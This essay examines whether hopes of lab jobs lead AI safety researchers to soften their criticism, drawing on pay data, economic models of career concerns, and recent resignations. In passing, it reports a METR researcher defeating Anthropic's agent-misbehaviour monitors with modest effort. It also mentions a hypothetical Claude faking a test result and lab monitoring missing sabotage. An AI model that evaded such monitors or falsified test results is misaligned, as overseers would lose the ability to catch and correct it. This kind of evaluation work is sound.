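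They do give up the shares. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI puts a value on these in its job advertisements, so nobody can work out the full difference in pay from public figures. Shares can end up worth more than the salary that came with them if the company's value rises fast, or much less than expected if it does badly. Anthropic also offers to match shares that its staff donate to charity, which could appeal to researchers who care little about being rich but would like to give a lot of money away.

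In London, Anthropic pays much more than UK AISI, even without counting shares. The bottom of Anthropic's salary range is 1.7 times the top of the range in which UK AISI says most of its offers fall. UK AISI has a generous pension scheme, but this doesn't close the gap. One of its research scientist posts offered a salary of £85,000, and UK AISI said the government would pay another £24,624 into the pension. The total is less than half of Anthropic's lowest London salary.

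The pay gap starts with fellowships, before researchers have jobs. Built In's *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week* reports the stipend for a 2026 cohort. That is well over twice what MATS pays, although MATS also covers housing and meals, which are expensive in Berkeley. Even the best-paid MATS residency pays slightly less than the bottom of OpenAI's salary range for alignment researchers.

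These figures mean that a researcher's alternatives to a lab job depend a great deal on where they live and what they can do. An experienced engineer in Berkeley who can get a job at METR would earn nearly the same salary as at a lab, while a researcher in London whose best alternative is the civil service would earn much less. Whether money on this scale makes people more careful about what they say is a separate question.

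### What the alternatives offer

Model access used to be one of the strongest arguments for joining a lab, but METR has weakened it. Its *Progress Report* (2026) describes a study of the risk that AI systems inside the labs could start operating without permission. METR's staff used the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and private information about how the companies used them. One METR researcher spent several weeks inside Anthropic testing the software that monitors its AI agents for serious misbehaviour, and disabled or fooled it with modest effort.

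A person at a single lab would not normally see the internal models of three competitors, so METR may now be the better place to assess risk across the industry. It isn't the better place to develop new ways to train models, because an evaluator tests what a lab has already built. METR is also small. It had about 31 technical staff in September 2025 and has hired since, including from top PhD programmes, but a team of that size can hire only a small fraction of the fellows who finish each year. Some of its posts also require long experience, such as at least eight years for the infrastructure engineer in the table.

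UK AISI is the largest public employer of safety researchers. AISI's *Careers* promises staff access to several frontier models before release, plenty of computing power, freedom to pursue research ideas without product pressure, and opportunities to publish. AISI can sponsor visas for almost any nationality in technical posts, although some posts require security vetting, which usually requires at least two years' residence in Britain. Despite the lower pay, it has attracted senior people from the labs, including its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, who previously led OpenAI's governance team.

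The institute's careers page, though, lists no open posts for technical researchers. Some may open soon, but a fellow can't count on any one alternative to be hiring when the fellowship ends.

Most of the other employers are tiny. More than half of the technical organisations in the 2025 headcount had five people or fewer, including the Alignment Research Center with four. Redwood Research had about 10 and Apollo Research 19. A group of five might hire one person in a good year, and is likely to want somebody who needs little supervision. Kidd told The Cognitive Revolution that many organisations have money to hire but struggle to find people who meet their standard, partly because new staff soon have to manage others. He said the best researchers will always find work in the field.

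Seniority therefore matters a great deal. A well-known researcher who loses any chance of working at Anthropic can still choose between several good employers. A recent fellow with one paper may have only one or two realistic prospects, and if the fellow's mentor works at a lab, that lab is probably one of them. Junior researchers thus have the fewest alternatives, as well as the least experience of criticising a powerful company and the smallest audience if they do.

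Researchers can also found their own organisations instead of joining a lab. In 2024 MATS knew of many alumni who were struggling to raise money for new projects. By January 2026 Kidd described about a dozen investment firms focused on AI safety, several programmes for founders and large sums available from Coefficient Giving. But starting an organisation takes skills that many researchers don't have, and founders still depend on investors or donors, though not on a lab.

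Universities may have more safety researchers than the labs. The 2025 headcount includes about 130 people in 15 university groups, compared with 90 at the four labs, and it probably misses many academics. But a place in one of these groups is often a PhD position, which lasts a few years, after which the person has to find a job again. It also requires the right qualifications. About 15% of MATS fellows have a PhD and about 20% have no bachelor's degree, according to Kidd. The labs' advertisements emphasise practical skill, so an engineer without a doctorate can be an excellent candidate for a lab but have almost no prospect of a professorship.

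Fellows depend on employers more than labs depend on the fellowships for recruits. In its advertisement for agent safety researchers, OpenAI tells applicants that they need no previous experience in safety, and welcomes people who have only recently come to think it important. Anthropic asks for some familiarity with safety research but looks mainly for strong engineers. A lab that preferred not to hire somebody from the safety community could therefore find someone outside it, perhaps someone who has never commented publicly on AI companies.

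Labs probably don't offer most of the desirable jobs for policy researchers. Governments, think tanks and advocacy groups employ nearly all of these researchers, and writing rules for the labs doesn't require access to a model's internal workings. Location and entry requirements do limit their options. A post in Washington or Brussels usually means living there, public institutions may require citizenship or a security clearance, and some want a law or policy degree. A Canadian policy fellow in London could find most of the field's jobs closed to them, whatever they have said about Anthropic.

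## How the prospect of a job can affect what a researcher says

A researcher who would like to work at Anthropic in two years knows that people who hire there may read what the researcher publishes today. Economists call this a career concern, meaning that people consider how their current work will affect the next employer's opinion of them. The early work on career concerns was about company managers, but some later models are about people whose job is to give an honest opinion.

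### Working for the next employer

Fama (1980), in *Agency Problems and the Theory of the Firm*, asked what keeps managers working hard for shareholders who own too little of any one company to supervise it. Other employers treat a company's results as information about its manager's talent, so a bad year lowers what the manager can earn later, even if it doesn't affect current pay. This gives managers a reason to work hard without anyone offering a bonus or making a threat.

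Holmström (1999), in *Managerial Incentive Problems*, put this into mathematics. Neither the worker nor the employers know how able the worker is. Employers see only results, which depend on ability, effort and luck, and they set future pay by their best guess at ability. The worker can't become abler but can work harder, so that the results look like those of an abler person. Employers expect this and allow for it, so they aren't fooled. The worker still has to keep it up, because anyone who stopped would look worse than they are. (Heinsalu (2018), in *Corrigendum to “Managerial Incentive Problems”*, corrected some of the mathematics without changing the results qualitatively.)

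Something similar could happen with politeness towards labs. If every applicant speaks a little more kindly of a lab than they feel, the lab learns nothing from the kindness, but anyone who was frank would stand out.

Holmström found that career motives can do good or harm, depending on how well the worker's career interests align with the employer's interests. For safety researchers, the public's interest matters too. A fellow who hopes to impress a lab will check an experiment carefully, which is good for everyone. Career motives become a problem when saying something useful to the public would make the lab think less of the researcher.

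### Agreeing with the boss

Prendergast (1993) showed in *A Theory of "Yes Men"* that an employer can encourage flattery even while wanting the truth. The blog post *Why Yes Men* explains the model in plain terms. A boss wants to know some quantity and has a rough estimate of it, and an employee can get a better estimate by working at it. The boss would like to reward careful work, but if nobody will ever learn the true answer, the boss can only judge the employee's answer by how close it is to the boss's own estimate. The employee therefore gains by finding out what the boss thinks and moving their answer towards it.

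Suppose an interviewer at a lab thinks there is a 5% chance that the lab's monitoring would miss a serious act of sabotage, while an applicant thinks the evidence suggests 30%. The interviewer can't quickly tell whether the applicant has noticed something important or is just careless. An applicant who expects to be thought careless might say 15% instead.

Prendergast found that a firm may do better to give up incentive pay, accepting less effort for more honesty. *Why Yes Men* points out a weakness in the model. It implies that a boss should hide their opinion until the work is done, but real bosses with yes-men usually make their opinions obvious. The post suggests that these bosses want to show who is in charge, or that their own superiors judge them by whether their staff agree with them. Labs also publish their views on AI risk at length, so an applicant hardly needs to guess what they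 are. An applicant's agreement with a lab is therefore very weak evidence of good judgement, even for the lab itself.

The model applies only to questions that nobody can check. It doesn't cover a fellow's report that Claude faked a test result, because the fellow can hand over the logs and the interviewer can rerun the test.

### Trying not to look biased

Advisers may misstate their views even if they care only about giving good advice. *Political Correctness* (Morris, 2001) describes a social scientist who isn't racist and concludes that affirmative action is a poor way to fight racism. Because a racist would also advise against it, the policymaker will think she is more likely to be racist if she gives her honest opinion, and will discount her advice on other questions. She may therefore recommend a policy she thinks is bad so that the policymaker listens to her next time.

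A lab could put a safety researcher in the same position. Suppose it sincerely wants to know whether the safeguards on a new model are adequate, and thinks there's an even chance that they are. Of every five researchers it might ask, four want to give the right answer, and one wants the lab to stop and would call any safeguards inadequate. The evidence points to the right answer three times in four. Assume for now that the honest researchers report whatever they find.

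If the safeguards are inadequate, an honest researcher will say so 75% of the time and the committed opponent 100% of the time. So if a researcher gives this warning and is right, the lab's confidence in their honesty falls from 80% to 75%. If the warning is wrong, the lab's confidence falls to 50%. A researcher who calls the safeguards adequate can't be the opponent, so the lab's confidence rises to 100%, even if the safeguards later fail.

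An honest researcher who has found a problem has a reason to keep it quiet. Morris proves that if future advice matters enough compared with the present question, the adviser's reports carry no information. This is guaranteed only when the present question is relatively unimportant, so the model gives more reason to expect silence about minor problems than about disasters. Morris's adviser wants a good reputation in order to have influence, but wanting one in order to get a job would have the same effect.

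The direction of the pressure depends on the audience. A donor who suspects researchers of being too close to the labs will be wary of reassuring reports, which gives an honest researcher a reason to sound more alarmed than they are. When listeners worry about bias in both directions and there are more than two possible answers, Morris expects advisers to give answers in the middle. A researcher who needs the goodwill of both Anthropic and its critics might describe nearly everything they study as a mixed picture, even when the evidence favors one side.

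Wanting a good reputation also restrains biased advisers and helps listeners spot them, so Morris doesn't recommend ignoring advisers' reputations. The problem doesn't arise for advisers who can prove what they saw. A researcher can prove that a model lied by showing the transcript, but can't prove an opinion on whether a lab's leaders will keep their promises.

### Why moderate critics keep quiet

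Morris built on an argument the economist Glenn Loury made in *Self-Censorship in Public Discourse* (1994). Loury assumes that the people most loyal to a community's values are usually also those who most want to stay in good standing, and that the community shuns people who say offensive things. Someone who says something offensive therefore probably cares less about good standing, and so is less likely to share the community's values. Listeners can reasonably draw this conclusion, but it leads loyal members to keep their criticisms to themselves. Only disloyal members then voice them, which makes the conclusion even more accurate.

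Loury's examples include American university presidents in the 1980s, when students demanded that universities sell their shares in companies operating in South Africa. A president could oppose apartheid and still think that selling was a mistake. But everyone knew that students would take an argument against selling as a sign that the president didn't oppose apartheid, and few presidents made one.

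In AI safety, the corresponding criticism might be that a lab's safety plan is too weak to justify training its next model. If most people who say this in public have given up on working with labs, a researcher who says it will seem to have given up too. A researcher who thinks labs do valuable work but this plan is bad has the most to lose from that impression.

Loury compares this to Gresham's law, by which bad money drives out good. Moderates keep their opinions to themselves for fear of being taken for zealots, and public debate becomes more polarised than opinion is. If this holds for AI safety researchers, the criticism of labs that reaches the public could be harsher than the typical researcher's private view, while a lot of milder criticism goes unspoken. In a later essay, *Self-Censorship, Social Information, and the Conditions of Public Reason*, Loury treats the problem as a failure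 of coordination, in which each moderate would be safer if the others also spoke, but none wants to go first.

The argument assumes that listeners know little else about the speaker. A researcher with a long record of fair comment should be safer, though Loury describes a case where a good record didn't help. Philipp Jenninger, the president of the West German parliament, was a well-known opponent of Nazism and supporter of Israel. In 1988 he gave a speech that bluntly described how ordinary Germans had seen Hitler's successes, and the uproar forced him to resign. Loury admits this doesn't exactly fit the theory, since nobody thought Jenninger was an antisemite.

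### What a critical article costs

A simple rule combines these arguments. A researcher speaks if they value speaking more than q × D, where q is how much they expect speaking to lower their chance of a lab job, and D is how much better that job is than their outside option.

Suppose a researcher would earn $300,000 a year more at a lab than in the best job elsewhere and expects to stay four years, so D is $1.2 million. That figure is too high for an engineer who could work at METR, unless the lab's shares do very well, but it's plausible for some researchers whose alternative is the civil service. The researcher believes a critical article would cut their chance of getting the lab job from 30% to 25%, so q is 5 percentage points. The expected cost of publishing is 5% of $1.2 million, or $60,000.

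The $60,000 is an average. In 19 cases out of 20 the article would make no difference, and in the other it would cost the full $1.2 million, so a cautious person might pay more than $60,000 to avoid the risk.

The table changes the starting case in several ways.

| Case | D | q | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | $1.2 million | 5 points | $60,000 |
| The best job elsewhere pays $200,000 a year more | $400,000 | 5 points | $20,000 |
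| The researcher doesn't want a lab job | $0 | 5 points | $0 |
| The researcher thinks labs never hire critics | $1.2 million | 30 points | $360,000 |
| The researcher thinks the article will impress the lab | $1.2 million | −4 points | −$48,000 |

Money here represents everything the researcher cares about. Some people want a lab job because they think it's where they can do the most to prevent a catastrophe, and for them D can be very large even if the pay is the same. But their concern for the public also makes them value speaking more, so it isn't obvious whether they will be more outspoken than people who just want a good salary. An article that stops a dangerous release could be worth a great deal to the public, but its author alone bears the career risk.

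The value of q can't exceed the researcher's current chance of a job. If D is $1.2 million, an unknown applicant with a 2% chance has at most $24,000 to lose, while an Anthropic fellow with a 35% chance, roughly the share of past fellows the company has hired, could lose up to $420,000. The pressure should therefore be greatest on people close to an offer, and they are often the outsiders who know the lab best.

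Researchers can also publish a softer version. Suppose the full article is worth $50,000 to its author, but publishing it would cost the author $60,000, so it stays unpublished. Without the passage accusing an executive of breaking a promise, the article is worth $35,000, but q falls to 1 point and the cost falls to $12,000. The author publishes the shorter version, and readers can't tell that anything is missing.

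### Criticising one lab or all of them

Labs compete for staff, so a researcher who offends one may still be welcome at another. Suppose a researcher has a 20% chance of an offer from each of two labs, would be equally happy at either, and the labs decide independently. The chance of at least one offer is 36%. If an article attacking one lab halves the chance of an offer there, the total falls to 28%, so q is 8 points. But if the other lab likes the article and its chance of making an offer rises to 30%, the total becomes 37%, slightly higher than it was before the article.

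Jan Leike is the best-known example of a rival lab hiring a critic. He left OpenAI in 2024, saying that its safety culture had fallen behind its products, and then joined Anthropic, as The Decoder's *OpenAI's former head of super AI alignment Jan Leike joins Anthropic* reports. Leike was already a leading figure in the field, so his case is weak evidence of how a rival would treat an unknown critic. Labs also recruit each other's safety staff without a public quarrel. The Decoder's *OpenAI safety researcher joins Anthropic's alignment team* describes the move of Andrea Vallone, who had spent three years at OpenAI and founded a research team there.

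Competition doesn't protect a researcher who criticises something that all the labs do. If an article argues that nobody should be racing to build more powerful models, and the chance of an offer halves at both labs, the chance of getting at least one offer falls from 36% to 19%. With D at $1.2 million, that costs the researcher an expected $204,000. One researcher made this kind of criticism after resigning from Anthropic in September 2026. Fortune (2026) quotes him as writing that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI "is acting responsibly", and that people at Anthropic understood the risks but were locked in a race.

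If this reasoning is right, the public will probably hear more about how the labs compare with each other than about whether any of them should be doing this work.

### Why belief is enough

Researchers who believe that criticizing a lab would hurt their chances of a job there can be silenced by that belief, even if the lab has never punished a critic and doesn't want to. For example, a researcher might decide not to publish a thoughtful criticism of OpenAI for fear of being rejected, when a hiring manager there might have been delighted to get an application from the person who wrote it.

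Experience does little to correct a mistaken belief of this kind, because labs rarely explain rejections and selective programmes reject nearly everyone. If 50 critics applied to a fellowship that accepts 2% of applicants, and it treated them like everyone else, there would be a 36% chance that none got in. Their friends might well conclude that the lab had a blacklist. If most potential critics keep quiet, there are also few critics to hire, so there are few examples to reassure other potential critics.

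A lab can promise not to hold criticism against applicants, but a lab that kept a blacklist would probably make the same promise. Hiring several junior people known for criticising the lab would be much more convincing.

### When criticism wins jobs

There is a good case that q is often negative. A lab needs people who can find mistakes, and a careful critique of its safety work shows publicly that the writer can. It also shows that the writer has read the lab's research closely, which most applicants probably haven't. For someone without a famous supervisor or well-known papers, a critique may be the quickest way to get noticed. If it raises their chance of a job from 2% to 6% and D is $1.2 million, it's worth $48,000 to them, twice the $24,000 they would lose if it ended their chance of a job.

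Economic theory supports this too. Fama, drawing on work by Watts and Zimmerman, argued that the market pays outside auditors largely according to how well they resist pressure to favour one group over another, such as managers over shareholders, so an auditor known for giving in is worth little. An independent evaluator such as METR is in a similar position, because its favourable reports would not reassure people if it were known for giving in.

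Defiance can also signal ability. In *Yes-Men and No-Men*, Kim and Ryu consider people whose instructions conflict with their own evidence. If only they know how accurate their evidence is, they may disobey to look able, since someone with poor information would have more reason to go along. One reader of *Why Yes Men* had worked in places where disagreeing with management was fashionable, partly because engineers wanted to look cleverer than their bosses. The reader guessed that this was more common in engineering and applied science, and frontier labs employ many engineers.

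This case is convincing for technical criticism, because a researcher who breaks a lab's safeguards and explains how has done what the lab pays its own staff to do. The case is much weaker for criticism of a lab's conduct. An article showing that a company broke a public commitment may be accurate and important, but it shows little about whether its author can run experiments. It may also make a manager wonder whether the author would leak documents or resign in protest. Some of these worries are reasonable, and a company has no obligation to hire people who think it shouldn't exist.

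So q is probably below zero for a good technical critique by an unknown researcher, close to zero for most other technical work, and above zero for attacks on a lab's leaders or its whole strategy. When q is negative, a researcher who hopes to win a job by finding fault has a reason to exaggerate the faults, just as Kim and Ryu's no-men disobey partly for show.

### Would more jobs outside the labs help?

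If D is the problem, donors and governments could reduce it by paying for better jobs elsewhere. In the starting case, raising the pay of the researcher's best alternative by $200,000 a year cuts the expected cost of criticism from $60,000 to $20,000. That would make many more critical articles worth publishing.

Extra jobs have this effect only if they are better than what the researcher could already get. Fifty new posts at £70,000 would make no difference to a researcher who can already find work at £100,000, but they could make a large difference to a recent fellow who might otherwise leave the field, and for whom D includes the risk of having no safety job.

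Better jobs elsewhere won't restore independence if those jobs also depend on the labs' goodwill. Suppose a new nonprofit pays as well as Anthropic and its work is just as interesting, so that D is zero. A fellow whose mentor works at Anthropic still needs the mentor's reference to get the nonprofit job. Suppose the fellow believes that a critical article would weaken the reference and cut the chance of getting that job by 10 percentage points. If the next-best job is worth $600,000 less over four years, the expected cost of the article is $60,000, the same as before the nonprofit existed.

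The need for model access causes a similar problem. A nonprofit that tests unreleased models depends on labs to provide them, so it may hesitate to hire someone who has just accused a lab of lying. Its existing staff may keep quiet for the same reason, even if their salaries are secure.

Jobs outside the labs would therefore do most for researchers' independence if the employer needs neither a lab's permission to do its work nor a lab's reference to judge applicants. A university group that studies downloadable models or a government body with a legal right to test models could meet both conditions. Fellowships could also help by giving each fellow with a lab mentor a second supervisor from elsewhere who knows the fellow's work well enough to write a reference.

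## What researchers say and leave unsaid about the labs

If the economic models are right, some safety researchers soften what they say about the labs, especially about the labs' conduct. Unpublished criticism can't be quoted, so the most direct evidence comes from people who have admitted to holding back.

### Admissions of holding back

Brangus, who heard such admissions from many safety researchers, warns newcomers not to mistake silence for approval. Friends of Brangus say that whenever they don't criticise someone in AI safety, many people assume they greatly admire that person. Readers also tend to take a well-known safety researcher's praise for one thing Anthropic did as a general endorsement, and Anthropic employees sometimes cite such praise as evidence that the company is great.

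Brangus's account of these admissions is one person's report, and it gives no names or numbers, so "many" could mean six people or sixty. Someone who thinks Anthropic is criticized too little may also hear such admissions more often than most people do. But Brangus has friends at Anthropic and considers OpenAI and xAI more irresponsible, so the account doesn't come from someone hostile to the company. Of the two reasons Brangus gives, wanting model access isn't about jobs, and hoping to work with a lab later could mean a joint project between the lab and a nonprofit rather than a job.

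A few people have described their own silence. One writer had heard that an early investor in Anthropic believed the company had a policy of not advancing the AI frontier, and mentioned this to several Anthropic employees at a happy hour. They seemed to find it odd too, and the conversation moved on. The writer later regretted letting it go. Nothing in the account suggests that the writer's job was at risk, and pressing the point might only have made the evening awkward.

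Another person had discussed the same policy with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, in October 2022 and had come away with the same impression as the investor, but disclosed the conversation only after the investor had talked about his own. Loury's moderates also wait for someone else to speak first, but ordinary discretion about a private conversation would explain the delay equally well.

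Someone anonymously posted a plea to Anthropic's staff not to release Claude. One reader doubted that an anonymous post was needed and suspected that Anthropic had already considered its points. Another disliked the post but wanted someone to write a more detailed one, because many newcomers thought well of Anthropic by default. The author later deleted most of the post.

These accounts make it likely that some researchers hold back, which is enough for the fourth premise. They don't show how many do, or how many of those do so because they hope for a job. No published survey of safety researchers appears to have measured either number.

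### Outsiders who criticise the labs openly

Many people outside the labs criticise them harshly. In 2025 one of them published a long post on Anthropic's governance. The author accused Anthropic's leaders of telling investors and recruits that they wouldn't push the frontier, then releasing Claude 3 Opus in March 2024, a model that Anthropic itself said pushed the frontier. The author also accused them of lobbying to weaken safety bills in California and New York, and questioned whether the directors chosen by Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust had the power to dismiss the chief executive. The post included questions for employees to ask themselves and the board, one of which was whether they could write down in advance what evidence would make them leave.

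These accusations concern the company's conduct, so they should do the most damage to an author's chances of working there. The author made them anyway, and one reader replied publicly that they largely agreed. Others were evidently willing to help the author but not to criticise Anthropic publicly themselves. The post cites unnamed people familiar with the leadership's thinking, and the author invited others to get in touch through the encrypted messaging app Signal. The sources' information reached the public, but readers couldn't judge how well placed they were to know it.

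Another critic complained that the safety community had kept supporting Anthropic as it moved towards commercial and military work. The careers adviser 80,000 Hours still recommended jobs there. The critic saw people raise concerns about premature releases in side conversations, while many writers on the main forum continued to support safety work at the company.

Anthropic has sometimes asked for criticism. A member of its Alignment Stress-Testing team, whose job includes finding the company's safety mistakes, publicly asked readers what Anthropic should do differently. The team member said readers could answer that it should shut down, but had heard that before and wouldn't find it very useful. The request is some evidence against the third premise, that researchers believe criticism would hurt their chances. Some applicants might still hesitate to answer in public, where the people who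 could hire them would see it.

People with no prospect of a lab job can also worry that a lab is using them. 不懂经 (2026) reports in *为什么顶尖的AI研究员，开始纷纷叛逃自己所在的公司？*, a Chinese commentary on interviews in New York Magazine, that Anthropic consulted religious thinkers about the morality of its models but declined to explain how their opinions affected its decisions. One of the thinkers wondered whether the company wanted them mainly for religious credibility.

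All this criticism shows that the hope of a lab job hasn't silenced the whole field. But the open critics may mostly be people who don't want a lab job, so their criticism doesn't show that people who do want one speak freely.

### Agreements not to criticise

Until 2024, some former lab employees kept quiet because of a contract. OpenAI asked departing staff to promise never to disparage the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Those who signed also had to keep the agreement secret, so they couldn't explain their silence. After the terms became public in May 2024, OpenAI removed them from its standard paperwork and released most former employees from the promise.

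A contract like this deters criticism much more strongly than the hope of a job does. A former employee with $1 million in shares could lose all of it by refusing to sign, while the applicant in the earlier example faced an expected cost of $60,000 for a critical article. The contract also affected people who didn't want to work for a lab again.

The next month, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter about the dangers of advanced AI, which Burga (2024), in *Employees Say OpenAI and Google DeepMind Are Hiding Dangers from the Public*, reported. The four signers who still worked at OpenAI withheld their names. They were a small minority of its staff. Most employees seemed content at the time and jobs there were still highly sought after, according to Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*

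Anthropic had used non-disparagement clauses too, in severance agreements. According to the 2025 post on its governance, the clauses were secret, and Anthropic rejected at least one attempt to push back against them and gave them up only after the criticism of OpenAI. An Anthropic co-founder had described the agreements as ambiguous, but former employees told the post's author that they were explicit. In October 2024 Anthropic updated its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its safety commitments, to promise that it would not use such clauses in ways that discourage people from raising safety concerns in public.

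It is less clear what departing staff sign now. In October 2026, 不懂经 wrote that companies may still require staff who leave to sign non-disparagement agreements to keep their vested shares. But the people New York Magazine interviewed had left in different years, so this could describe OpenAI's old agreements.

The case of Jacob Coxon is a better indication. He moved from OpenAI to Anthropic in May 2026 and criticised both when he resigned in September. He still owns OpenAI shares, according to Mills (2026) in *Scoop*. Under the old terms, criticising OpenAI would have put those shares at risk. He may have had better terms than other departing employees, but his case suggests that OpenAI no longer routinely uses shares to keep former employees silent.

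### Staff who speak while employed

In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support international work on tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. By September, more than 1,300 had signed, including senior researchers at OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*.

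Each signer took little risk, because a lab that wanted to punish them would have had to punish many of its own staff. The letter was also a request to the government, not a complaint about an employer. It is good evidence that many lab employees worry about the pace of AI development, but only weak evidence that they feel free to criticise their employer.

Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's alignment science lead and the first MATS mentor, went further when Coxon resigned. He publicly agreed with Coxon that people at Anthropic believe AI could kill everyone, and he put the chance above 10% within the next decade. He added that Anthropic was trying its best, but that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", as Newport quotes him. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team at Anthropic, wrote in a personal capacity that more senior employees were generally more concerned.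 He said the companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors.

Neither of them waited for Amodei, who then said he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him" (paddo, 2026, *I Agree With Jacob*). Amodei also published a plan under which Anthropic would keep building. Clearly, someone could agree with Coxon about the danger and still hold a senior job at the company.

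Hubinger did not endorse everything Coxon wrote, however. Coxon had called both companies irresponsible, while Hubinger said Anthropic was doing its best. Marks came closer to criticising the labs' conduct, but his explanation applied to all of them. This fits the prediction that people close to a lab will speak more freely about AI than about the company. But Hubinger may simply have said what he believes, that Anthropic is dangerous and well-intentioned.

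Some sceptics wouldn't count warnings of extinction as criticism of the labs. Ball argues in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* that the industry itself has imposed the idea that AI could destroy humanity. A company that sells AI may gain when people think the technology is immensely powerful. But it gains much less when its own head of alignment says it has no plan for controlling superintelligence, particularly when it is about to sell shares to the public, as Anthropic was, at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion.

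Public and private opinion also seem fairly close on the size of the risk. Nolan compares Hubinger's estimate with a 2022 AI Impacts survey of machine learning researchers. The typical respondent put a 10% chance on humans losing control of advanced AI with results as bad as extinction. The survey was four years old and covered a much wider group than safety researchers. It also had no questions about particular companies, the topic on which people are most likely to withhold criticism.

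Two senior OpenAI staff have also voiced doubts. Hours before Coxon's post, Aidan Clark, the company's vice-president of research, wrote that he was asking himself for the first time whether things were moving too fast, according to Slashdot's *AI Insiders Issue New Warnings* (2026). Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, had just called racing towards self-improving AI risky and supported binding rules for all the companies.

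Curi (2026), in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, links researchers' freedom to speak openly to the extreme scarcity of the best ones. Some have pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars with favourable vesting schedules, and the labs largely let them argue on social media. They have used this freedom to criticise conduct as well as to discuss risk. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dropped plans to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had openly criticised. Employees also say they helped persuade OpenAI to work with state lawmakers instead of resisting regulation, and the company has since backed a transparency bill in Illinois and an auditing bill in California.

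OpenAI's spokesperson attributed the company's policy positions to what it was seeing in its technology. The employees may be exaggerating their influence, but they criticised their employer's political allies in public and apparently kept their jobs. Few MATS fellows have such leverage, so the fact that senior staff speak out is poor evidence of how freely the people with the most to lose can speak.

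On October 1, 2026, OpenAI fired three employees for allegedly mishandling sensitive information. It said they had broken the trust needed to keep its systems safe, while Curi presents the dismissals as a sign that OpenAI has limited tolerance for dissent. Most companies would fire employees who leaked secrets, but a junior researcher who hears only that OpenAI fired three people during a public argument over safety may still become more cautious.

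Brangus has the impression that being extremely critical of Anthropic is frowned upon inside the company. Brangus also describes subtler pressures on staff from owning shares worth millions and having close friends there. One researcher who left Open Philanthropy for Anthropic wrote publicly about limiting the financial pressure by keeping personal spending low enough to be comfortable leaving the company or seeing its shares fall, but admitted that some risk of distorted incentives remained. A reader asked why the researcher was accepting shares at all, arguing that someone who evaluates Claude's character shouldn't lose a fortune by concluding that it is unsafe.

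### Researchers who resigned in public

In February 2026 at least four senior people left OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI within about a week, several of them very publicly. Tech Brew's *One exit after another* (2026) calls this "loud quitting" and notes that their reasons varied.

Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's Safeguards Research team, posted a two-page letter when he left. He warned that the world was in peril and wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it is to let values govern actions. But he didn't specify why he was leaving, according to Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). He hoped to study poetry next, so he had little to lose by offending Anthropic, yet he made no accusation against the company that a reader could check.

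Zoë Hitzig was far more specific. After two years as a researcher at OpenAI, she resigned in a New York Times essay that criticised the company's advertising strategy and warned that ChatGPT could manipulate its users, according to CNN (2026). Her colleagues were likely to see the essay. Hitzig is an economist and held a fellowship at Harvard, so she had good career options outside the labs.

Coxon's resignation drew much more attention. By September 13 his seven posts had 169 million views, 28 times as many as Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI in 2024, according to paddo. Timing explains part of the difference. American opinion had turned against data centres in February and March 2026, while earlier critics such as Leike had spoken without that public anger behind them (Fortune, 2026). *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes how the chief executives' own calls for a slowdown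 then kept the subject in the news. The increase in attention therefore doesn't by itself show that researchers had suddenly become more outspoken, because the audience had changed too.

Coxon was 27 and worked on pretraining, which makes models more powerful, rather than on safety. He criticised the race between the labs, wrote that OpenAI's staff had not deeply taken in what was at stake, and urged other lab researchers to demand different conditions. He told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors, but he worried that a company under pressure to race would eventually have to.

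He left after four months, two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested. He would have lost those shares even if he had left silently on the same day, so giving them up shows only how much he wanted to leave. By speaking out, he also gave up whatever chance he still had of another lab job and accepted any effect on his OpenAI shares. Other researchers who resigned over safety had mostly worked for years and had presumably received their shares by then, Mills notes, so leaving cost them less.

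Joe Benton had left Anthropic's safety team about two weeks before Coxon's resignation. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026), he writes that he had planned to explain his reasons at some point, but that Coxon's resignation made him want to speak right away.

Benton thought that competition pushes every frontier lab to spend too little on safety, and that Anthropic had avoided an incident as severe as OpenAI's partly by luck. He wanted labs to disclose more about their progress towards self-improving AI, report dangerous incidents and let outsiders check whether they follow adequate safety plans. He described many of his former colleagues as terrified. They felt trapped because continuing their work might contribute to enormous harm, but less conscientious people would replace them if they stopped.

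Benton published his essay after leaving Anthropic and before joining METR, which may be when such a researcher is freest to speak. METR offers salaries similar to the labs', but it depends on the labs for model access and limits what its staff say about them.

In early December, Shaya Zarkesh, another former Anthropic researcher, argued in a letter to former colleagues that Anthropic could do little to influence rival labs by setting a good example unless the labs also trusted and cooperated with one another, according to EconoTimes' *Former Anthropic Researcher Says AI Safety May Require Trust Among Rival Labs*. This is the kind of moderate criticism of strategy that Loury's model predicts people will keep to themselves, and Zarkesh made it after leaving Anthropic.

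New York Magazine interviewed eight former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. According to 不懂经, most had known about the dangers when they joined but later lost trust in the companies' leaders. One complaint was that leaders listened earnestly, promised to change and then did nothing. Not all of them left in protest, and some thought they could study unemployment better from outside the labs. Former lab employees have founded independent auditing organisations such as AVERI.

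Most of these critics did not make their criticisms public until they left. They may have been holding back or may have formed their views only shortly before leaving, and it is rarely clear from their letters which was the case.

The journalist Jacob Silverman reportedly charged in The New York Times that resignation letters serve as cover letters for the next job. Benton's essay fits this charge best, since he argues for independent assessment and was about to join an independent assessor, but he already had that job. The others fit less well. Sharma planned to study poetry, and Coxon criticised both of the labs that had employed him, which probably wouldn't help him get hired at a third, though it might impress an advocacy group.

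If Silverman's charge is right, career incentives encourage people leaving the labs to exaggerate their criticism rather than suppress it. Researchers who still want to work at a lab would gain nothing by exaggerating, because the rewards all come from outside the labs.

### How to measure what goes unsaid

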